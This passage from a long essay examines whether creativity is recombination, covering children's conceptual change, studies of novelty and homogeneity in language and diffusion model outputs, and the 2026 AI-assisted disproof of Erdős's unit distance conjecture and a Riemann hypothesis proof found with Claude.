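Other conceptual changes divide one concept into two. Young children often treat weight and density as a single quality, heaviness, and many say that a tiny piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. Later they learn to separate how heavy something is from how heavy it is for its size. An adult can define density by combining two concepts, as weight divided by volume, but a child who has not yet separated weight from density lacks the adult concept of weight which that definition requires.

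A recombination theorist can answer that the child already has smaller parts, such as the pressure of an object on the hand and the space it fills, and learns to arrange them differently. This may be true, but if the theorist can always propose smaller parts after the fact, no evidence could count against the claim that everything is recombination. To test the claim, researchers would have to identify the child's starting concepts first, then show that the new concept can be built from them.

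In science, Thagard (1997) counts sound wave, bacterial infection and natural selection among the creative combinations of existing concepts. Each name joins two familiar terms, which supports this view, but a name can stay the same while the concept behind it changes. Waves on water move up and down across the surface, whereas sound in air consists of changes in pressure. Physicists count both as waves because they widened the concept. Combining "sound" and "wave" may have started this change, but it did not supply the later physics.

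### Perception, purpose and feeling

Some discoveries depend on seeing something that nobody had thought of. Alexander Fleming returned from a holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and was destroying the bacteria around it. He would never have planned this experiment, because nobody knew that moulds could do this. Simonton treats the discovery as a combination that had no chance of occurring to Fleming in advance (p = 0). Fleming was familiar with both mould and dead bacteria, but an accident put them together. His contribution was to notice that it mattered, when other bacteriologists might have thrown the dish away. Chance played a significant part in about a quarter of the discoveries in Thagard's analysis.

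Skilled perception can also make a difference when everyone is looking at the same thing. According to Simonton, other astronomers overlooked the mountains on the Moon, but Galileo, who had trained in art, recognised them from the pattern of light and shadow. The result can fairly be described as a recombination of a painter's knowledge and an astronomer's observation, but that description leaves out the trained perception that made the connection possible.

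Purpose matters because there are far too many combinations to try. With T parts, the number of possible sets of m parts is:

T! / (m! × (T − m)!)

The roughly 161,000 patent codes can form about 13 billion pairs and almost 700 trillion sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are as pointless as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues imagine. Youn and colleagues also found that inventors reuse combinations much more often than a random search would. People must therefore narrow the search before they begin, and having a goal is one obvious way to do so.

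Campbell and Simonton include selection in their accounts of creativity, so even in those accounts recombination is only part of the explanation. Two people with the same knowledge may produce very different work because one of them is working on a better problem or has better judgment. Moody's philosophy thesis *Beyond Stochastic Parrots* (2025) therefore distinguishes the creative product from the creative producer, who must also show purpose, understanding, judgment and continuous evaluation.

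Success is not a perfect guide to creativity either. Moody discusses an example from the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive the truths of arithmetic from logic. Frege's system turned out to contain a contradiction, so it failed at its main aim. In Simonton's formula, that would mean a low u and so a low score, yet few people would call the work uncreative. Simonton could answer that parts of the system were useful even though the whole was not. Hills and Bird think Frege's work would have been creative even if it had never helped anyone.

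Feeling is the hardest of these to explain as a combination of parts. In The MIT Press Reader, Keith Holyoak says that the essential point of most art, most obviously music and lyric poetry, is to convey an emotional experience. Simonton maintains that art is combinatorial too. Picasso's *Guernica*, for example, reworks images from one of his earlier etchings. Feelings could also be part of the material, since artists draw on their own lives more freely than physicists do. They could also affect selection, as when a painter rejects an image because it feels wrong. The theory can therefore include feeling, but a list of the images in *Guernica* would not explain why Picasso wanted to paint the bombing of a town or why he kept the images he did.

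The strongest claim the evidence supports is that people nearly always make new things by reworking concepts, methods and images they already have, and that even highly original work usually keeps most of what came before. Recombination is probably the most common way to rework them, but people also modify single examples, change rules and divide concepts. The evidence does not establish that every human idea is a combination of earlier ones, because the patent and citation studies could not detect an exception and the experiments with children can be interpreted either way.

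## How original and how varied is the work that models produce?

Researchers who study recombination in people have to use patents, reference lists and drawings to infer which parts people combined. With some models, they can check more directly by searching the training text, which the developers have published. The answer still depends on whether "original" means that the wording does not appear in the training data, that a reader finds the work original, or that the work differs from the other answers models give.

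A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it invents an excellent metaphor and gives it to everyone who asks. It has not copied the metaphor, and each reader will find it original, but its answers have no variety. If it instead produced strings of random words, its answers would be new and all different, but no reader would call them creative.

### Searching for copied text

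Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced the Creativity Index in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. They suspected that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from the people whose writing is on the web. Their program therefore tries to rebuild a text from word sequences that occur in a collection of 900 million web documents. For a minimum length L, a word counts as unique if it belongs to no matching sequence of L words or more:

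uniq(L) = number of unique words / total number of words

Suppose a sentence has twelve words, and the longest part of it found on the web is its first seven words. If the program looks for matches of at least five words, the other five words count as unique, so uniq(5) = 5/12, or 0.42. If it looks for matches of at least eight words, it finds none, so uniq(8) = 1. The Creativity Index adds these values over a range of lengths, so a text that shares only short phrases with the web scores higher than one that shares long passages.

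Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. When the program also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew from 52.2% to 102.5%. This wider gap fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Training with human feedback lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average.

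The web collection was only a stand-in for the models' training text. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, searched the actual training text of two families of open models and found that later training had the opposite effect. In poetry, 41.3% of the five-word sequences from the base version of OLMo-7B were absent from its training text, compared with 70.5% from the version trained to follow instructions. They had only one such pair to compare, but it shows that further training does not always increase copying.

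Padmakumar and colleagues also combined the share of unseen sequences (o) with a quality score (q), both from 0 to 1:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

This score is low if either part is low, so nonsense does not count as novel. Raising the model's temperature setting first increased novelty by making the wording less familiar, then reduced it by making the quality worse.

### Pictures made from patches

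Image models show more clearly how something new can come from training data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. A model that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why, and what real models do instead.

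Apart from a scaling factor, the ideal direction in which to change a noisy picture φ is:

Σᵢ Wᵢ (a·xᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is a training picture, a is the factor by which the noise process has faded it, and Wᵢ is the probability that φ began as xᵢ. Each training picture pulls φ towards itself in proportion to that probability. As φ gets closer to one picture, that picture's probability rises and its pull gets stronger, until φ becomes a copy of it.

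A convolutional network cannot calculate this direction because it changes each pixel based only on the small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere, so it mostly has no information about where in the picture the patch is. Kamb and Ganguli worked out that the best a network with these limits could do is move each pixel towards the training patches that its surroundings most resemble. Those patches can come from any part of any training picture, so distant parts of the new picture end up matching different training pictures.

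Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could produce only those two. A model limited to patches of three by three pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. This allows broad stripes but not a single black pixel on a white background, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with picture size.

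To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and trained networks the same starting noise. On four sets of small images, the formula accounted for about 94% to 96% of the variation in a typical output from the best-matched network. The formula also predicted mistakes, such as shirts with three sleeves. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a network can start a sleeve in one place without information about how many there are elsewhere.

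The match was weaker, at about 77%, for a network that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. This network often seemed to form a coherent object out of the mosaic. Most modern image generators use attention, so the theory explains only part of what they do. Language models can also use information from anywhere in a prompt.

The patch mosaic is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, but the parts are groups of pixels rather than ideas. It shows that a picture can be very different from every training picture even though the network that made it has no concept of a shirt, so new output alone doesn't show that a model has concepts.

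### Can a picture be traced to one artist?

Another way to test for copying is to remove a picture from the training data and see whether the output changes. Retraining a model for every picture removed would take far too much computation, so Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, trained many small diffusion models on different selections of pictures and averaged their predictions. With four small models, for example, six pictures can each go to a different pair. To remove one picture, the researchers switch off the two models trained on it. Each of the other five pictures was used to train at least one of the remaining models.

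Dai and Gifford trained 24 such systems on between 256 and 162,770 pictures. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change from removing any one training picture, or all the pictures of one person or by one artist. The change shrank as the training set grew. In one case, the training picture most similar to a generated one was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's work, the generated picture stayed largely the same. Resemblance to a training picture is therefore weak evidence that the training picture was the source.

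In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford concludes that such models are creative and "not simply copying what they are fed". The experiment supports the claim about copying better than the claim about creativity, because the pictures still depend on the training set as a whole. Removing one of 744 artists leaves 743 others, many of whom may have painted similar skies, and Dai and Gifford suggest that the important features recur throughout the training set.

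Dai and Gifford cite exceptions from earlier research, in which commercial-scale models produced near-identical copies of training pictures at a rate of around one in a million. Nobody has established whether large language models lose the connection to individual sources in the same way.

### What readers judge original

Unfamiliar wording is a poor guide to what readers consider creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers examined expressions in fiction from the *New Yorker* and in passages by models. An expression counted as creative if it was new, made sense and fitted its context. For the quarter of expressions with the least familiar wording, about 91% of the writers' judgments were "not creative".

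GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording was new, but it did not fit the passage. A writer praised a line from a human story, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", although its word sequences are fairly common. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors, but that comparison used only five passages from each model.

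Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found no such gap. Readers who did not know the source rated 100 stories by people and 100 stories by five models for creativity. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 and the models' stories 3.27, but the difference was not significant. The human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories people posted online, so the models had to match a much lower standard than the *New Yorker*'s. The readers also judged whole stories, where a few awkward expressions may matter less.

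The Creativity Index had almost no relation to these readers' judgments of creativity (a correlation of 0.07). An AI judge was also a poor substitute for the readers, because it gave every AI story full marks for creativity and rated the human stories slightly lower. Studies that rely on AI judges, as Padmakumar and colleagues did for their quality scores, may therefore overrate models.

A model's ideas can also rate highly one by one but vary little as a group. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel than the experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. Si and colleagues also found that their system's ideas lacked diversity.

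### Thousands of scientists rate ideas from their own papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They took the research puzzle and background from each of 121,640 recent papers, left out the hypotheses, and had 26 models propose their own. Each participating author of a paper then rated five of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them remained after quality checks.

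Bao and colleagues measured variety by converting the hypotheses into vectors and comparing those, rather than by using the ratings. The 19 models that answer without a separate reasoning stage proposed similar ideas. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range, which was not significantly different from that of the human authors. This is good evidence that language models are not inherently limited to a narrow range of ideas. However, comparing vectors cannot distinguish a new mechanism from a familiar one applied to a new subject.

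The models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect on memory", where others would expect an effect. Human researchers did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. When the researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, there was still a 90.6% chance that none of the models would. The researchers had some advantage, since they may have seen early results that pointed towards no effect.

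In the ratings, the scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended more than twice as much on whether it was probably true as on whether it was novel. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Even if a model offers a wide range of ideas, the people choosing among them may narrow that range. The ratings do not show whether the AI ideas were more or less original than human ones, because the scientists knew that an AI had written them and did not rate their colleagues' ideas for comparison.

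### Do different models give the same answers?

Homogeneity is the tendency of outputs, from one model or several, to resemble one another. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 70 models. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

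Their most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time, where they reported that the answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 750 answers from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers containing several metaphors. In the original researchers' data, a river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. There was one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives, not two groups. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

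They also questioned what a similarity of 0.8 means, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and some vocabulary. To find out, they compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
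| Same request, all answers | 61.2% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much, but not all, of the similarity they measured therefore comes from answering the same request.

Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. A comparison with people matters because they have described time as a river since ancient Greece, and many people might give that answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that most of the submissions were AI-written.

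Lai, Beaty and colleagues (2026) did include a human comparison, but for a different task. In *Q&A*, an interview published by Penn State, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty told McAuliffe (2026) that they had compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns writing stories and thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork. The human pairs thought of about 10 uses per object, and the pairs with AI about 12.

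The AI's ideas at first seemed more original, but they were about 13 words long, compared with three for people. Once the researchers accounted for length, the advantage disappeared. Across the whole group, people who worked with AI had ideas that were more alike than those of people who worked with another person. Some of this similarity is to be expected, because 72 people shared one kind of partner while each person in the other group had a different one. But the difference remained even when the researchers left out the partners' ideas. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged when their partner was an AI.

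### Lack of concepts, or an effect of training and sampling?

A model might repeat itself because it has no other ideas. It might also have other ideas but rarely produce them, because of either how developers trained it or how it picks an answer. If the model lacked the ideas, changes to its later training should make little difference.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this with Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. All the versions start from the same base model, which developers usually train first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues ran 13 versions on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the meaning of their answers varied. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

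| Version | After example answers | After better and worse pairs | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained only with rewards | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned from example answers from just two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and regained some variety after training on examples from more sources. This is strong evidence that training data cause much of the sameness.

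Lower variety is not always a loss, since some of the base model's variety was mistakes. In story writing, 16 stories from the base model were about as varied as seven completely different ones, and that figure fell to fewer than three after training. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Their vocabulary became more varied even as the stories became more alike, so a search for repeated wording would have missed the change.

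These results complicate Bao and colleagues' explanation that reasoning broadens a model's ideas. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think version's written reasoning, its answers stayed about as varied. The reasoning models in the larger study may have produced a wider range of ideas because of their training, not because they reasoned before answering.

Some of the narrowing may come from the people who rate answers for developers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to prefer the answers that a base model already finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learns from these preferences will favour conventional answers. But the paper also reports that some models are more varied than their target, and that further training can correct both too little variety and too much.

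A small part of the training data can also have a large effect on what a model writes. Several leading models keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces this pattern in Olmo 3 to about 3.8% of the stories in its later training (3,053 of 78,958), each containing at least one of 11 unusual words typical of the pattern. The model was therefore not just reproducing what was most common in its training data.

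Sampling adds to the repetition. If a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8, it will choose it in about 40 of 50 separate conversations, even if it knows dozens of other metaphors. A person asked 50 times would soon try something else, but the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This can help because, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues, a model may describe a range of answers correctly but fail to reproduce that range when it gives one answer at a time.

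With metaphors about time, too, the models could produce alternatives but usually chose a river when they gave just one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 85.1% of the answers with only one metaphor used a river. Most of the rare metaphors came from the 132 answers that listed several.

Models may still have a limited range of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. More answers were also impossible to classify, so the test doesn't show whether the models had run out of ideas.

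The shortage of null hypotheses follows a different pattern, because base models did not consistently propose more of them than models with later training. Bao and colleagues suggest the cause may be the scientific literature, since scientists are much more likely to publish positive results. The models probably don't lack the concept, because "no effect" is a simple idea and some models occasionally proposed it.

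Sameness is therefore weak evidence that models lack concepts. People with rich concepts can also produce work that is much alike. Nearly all of Ward's students, for example, gave their alien animals familiar senses and limbs. Averages over thousands of answers also don't show how good a model's best idea is, which matters because a discovery may need only one good idea.

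## Did the discoveries AI made in 2026 need new ideas?

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, it was the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A problem that has gone unsolved for decades may need a new idea, or known ideas that nobody has put together. Mathematicians can say fairly well which of these the Erdős result needed, but they have only begun to read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

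### Erdős's question and his grid

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. For large n, Erdős arranged the points in a square grid.

The trick is to choose a distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrink the grid until that distance equals 1. If two points are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically, their squared distance is a² + b². A squared distance of 65 occurs often because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting all directions, a point in the middle of the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65.

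Prime numbers explain why 65 works. The point (a, b) can be written as the number a + bi, where i² = −1, and some primes split into two factors of this form. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65, so (2 + i)(3 + 2i) gives 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) gives 8 − i. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices but also increases the distance. The table shows the effect in a grid of 100 by 100 points.

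| Squared distance | Primes | Neighbours in an unlimited grid | Pairs among the 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 38,808 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | 72,144 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | 98,176 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 | 0 |

With the fourth prime, the distance is longer than the grid's diagonal, so no pairs remain. A larger grid has room for more primes, which is how Erdős got at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

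### Fixed primes and growing number systems

OpenAI's model found arrangements that keep the exponent above 1. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

Erdős used more primes within one number system, the numbers a + bi, while the model kept the primes fixed and used ever larger number systems. A system's degree is the number of ordinary coordinates that each of its numbers needs. The numbers a + bi have degree 2. Adding √5 gives numbers of the form a + bi + c√5 + di√5, which have degree 4.

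The same prime can split into more factors as the degree rises. The shorter proof uses the prime 101, which equals (10 + i)(10 − i) and also (11 + 2√5)(11 − 2√5). In a system that contains both i and √5, it splits into four factors. In every system the proof uses, the number of factors of 101 equals the degree. These factors come in pairs, and each pair offers a choice, as 5 and 13 did in the grid, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the degree.

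Two problems also grow with the size of the system. In a large system the factors may not be ordinary numbers, and only some combinations of them produce an ordinary number. The system's numbers can also be more thinly spread, leaving fewer within a given range. But in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build endless towers of number systems in which both problems grow by at most a fixed factor for each unit of degree. The proof uses high powers of 101 to make the gain larger than that factor.

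The last step turns numbers into points. Each number in a large system has several versions, much as 1 + √5 has the partner 1 − √5. The proof takes the numbers whose versions all lie within a fixed range and plots one version of each in the plane. The special numbers built from the factors of 101 have size exactly 1 in every version. Adding one of them to a plotted number therefore gives a number one unit away, which is also plotted if all its versions stay within the range.

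An invented example shows why this changes the exponent. Suppose each step up the tower multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of pairs by 110. After f steps there are n = 100^f points and 110^f pairs. Since log 110 / log 100 is about 1.02, the number of pairs is about n^1.02, however large f becomes. The real exponent in the shorter proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) raised it to 1.014 in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*. A 1984 result shows that the exponent cannot exceed 4/3.

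Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Coding theorists had used Golod and Shafarevich's towers for decades. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make infinitely many primes split all the way up a tower, and Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument on a different problem. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient, though they also list earlier geometric constructions that used infinite sequences of number systems. The new idea was to use such a sequence for points in a plane.

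### Why mathematicians had missed it

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. He argues that a human solver would have had to meet four conditions, each of them unlikely:

1. Spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. Try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős often said he believed it.
3. Expect enough from other number systems to explore them at length.
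4. Know enough class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing results about infinite towers would complete the argument.

The first two are about time and willingness, and the fourth is about knowledge. Only the third comes close to requiring a new idea, and Will Sawin's comment explains why it was hard to meet. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to pick another number system, keep it fixed, and let the range of numbers grow, as Erdős did. Sawin calculates that this gives essentially the same bound as the original grid for any choice of system. A mathematician who tried it would see no sign that the system mattered, and so no reason to try a sequence of systems. The bound improves only when the range stays fixed and the degree of the system grows.

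Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems whose degree stayed below a limit. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, which turned out to be the decisive move, but he didn't pursue it. He calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine mathematicians' combined expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent a similar amount of time looking. This can no longer be tested, because every suitable expert now knows the answer. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

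The model's written reasoning is better evidence of where the idea came from. Arul Shankar reports that the model mostly tried to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture, and that it went quickly through ideas from many areas before reaching the crucial one and working it out methodically. According to one passage of the reasoning, the enormous degree of some examples may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar calls the proof very "human" and concludes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas".

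Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, said that nobody intervened once the model had the problem, and that people helped afterwards with the presentation. This makes the result a strong candidate for the unprompted spark that Holyoak said no AI had produced, although the link between the grid and number systems was already familiar.

Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Bloom gives only a qualified yes on whether the unit distance result improves the understanding of geometry. It shows that number theory is more useful to geometry than geometers suspected, but it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have required.

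### How many hints would an expert need?

Gowers at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and felt relieved the next morning when he learned that it was a disproof. In Alon and colleagues, he explains the relief with a measure of difficulty that he has discussed with his research group in Cambridge. The measure is roughly

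2^k + t

where k is the length in bits of a hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try every possible hint of that length, and there are 2^k of them.

Suppose that testing one hint takes an hour, and that longer hints shorten the remaining work as in this invented case:

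| Bits of hint (k) | Hours to try every hint (2^k) | Hours to finish (t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 | 108 |
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,026 |

The lowest total is 84, so the proof's difficulty is 84. The ten-bit hint almost reveals the proof, but finding the hint takes too long.

Gowers imagines a few hints for the unit distance problem. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is, in effect, to generalise the best known construction. The third, which Sawin suggested to him, is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the size of the primes limited. The first two apply to almost any problem, so a book of standard hints could give them very short codes. Gowers would count a surprising hint as longer, though. "Look for a counterexample" answers a single yes-or-no question, but an expert who thought the conjecture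 had only a 1 in 16 chance of being false would learn −log₂(1/16), or 4 bits, from it.

Gowers guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short. He thinks that a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, on the number of different distances among n points, would have needed a much longer one because it used several surprising ideas. On this view, AI has an advantage when few hints are missing, since a model can draw on most of the literature and spend time on unlikely options.

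He calls this speculation and partly acknowledges a weakness in the measure. Nobody has a neutral way to encode hints, and a hint looks more obvious once the proof is known. Tsimerman also warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished. Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

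The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by little more than √x.

In the 1940s, mathematicians proved a similar statement about equations over finite number systems, and around 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simpler way to prove such results. He built a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3, because both the function and its rate of change are zero there. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so if each point accounts for several of them, there can't be many points.

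Whole numbers have no rate of change, so it was unclear what could replace the repeated zeros in a proof about primes. Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and that he guided the work towards the corresponding case for primes. The replacement was a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way to turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another kind, and each lift in the chain replaces one more repeated zero. Claude proposed that a sum over primes up to x needs a chain of about √x lifts.

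Claude also did much of the technical work in an area that Alpöge says he does not know well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument is an analogy in Gentner's sense, since a lift matches a repeated zero in its role in the proof, not in its appearance. But mathematicians have compared whole numbers with these finite systems for about a century, and Alpöge chose to build on Stepanov's method. Claude helped find what should correspond to what, and then made the analogy work. Compared with the unit distance proof, the result is therefore weaker evidence that a model can notice a useful source unprompted, but stronger evidence that it can develop one. This division of credit is based on the recollection of one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

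### Did the proof need new mathematics?

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls two predictions by the mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026, Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, he said on a podcast that the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics.

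Tao was clearly wrong about the date. He may have been right in March, because one of the two possibilities he named was a new connection, and using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros could be that connection.

The judgement is early. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check establishes that the proof is correct, but it doesn't explain the ideas. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary language ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

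He seems to have been right about that. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a complete account in about 700 pages, following another mathematician's shorter arrangement of Alpöge's argument. It proves a more general statement that includes the original hypothesis. The central step measures, in effect, the volume spanned by a set of highly symmetric functions from one family. Separate parts of the proof show that this volume can't be too large or too small. These two limits force the error in a weighted count of primes to be small.

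Liu's account relies only on results that it proves itself or that were already in the literature. This is some evidence that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. It isn't conclusive, because a proof can introduce a new concept defined entirely in terms of old ones, or use known results in a way nobody had imagined.

Other mathematicians can already use the method. On November 29, Liu and the company AxiomMath released independent preprints that apply the same strategy to a wider class of functions. Experts are also discussing it. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 for Thorne's talk, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

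The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not given any. Their objection doesn't settle whether the ideas are new, since a proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are unfamiliar or because it combines a huge number of familiar ones.

### A map of five proofs

Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof ranges across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited mathematics papers into 35 fields, then assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. AI helped find the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

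The map has two measures. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if all the steps are in the same field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. The second is the share of links that connect steps in different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29% of its links connecting different fields.

This fits what mathematicians have told Zador about AI proofs, but it is weak evidence for a general difference between AI and people. The five proofs are of five different theorems, so differences between them could come from the problem rather than the solver. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, assigned each step automatically, using the names of its file and of the results in that file. He used an even rougher method for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Unnecessary detours could also make a proof look broader,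 and Alpöge expected his proof to contain many. The map also doesn't distinguish new links from old ones, so a connection that number theorists have used for fifty years counts as much as one that Claude was the first to make.

Zador compares Claude's approach with that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. He is right about the breadth of the search but underrates the importance of choosing which routes to explore. Ten options at each of 50 steps give 10^50 possible routes, too many to try them all, so a model, like a person combining ideas, has to pick the promising ones.

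### Solving problems, connecting fields and founding theories

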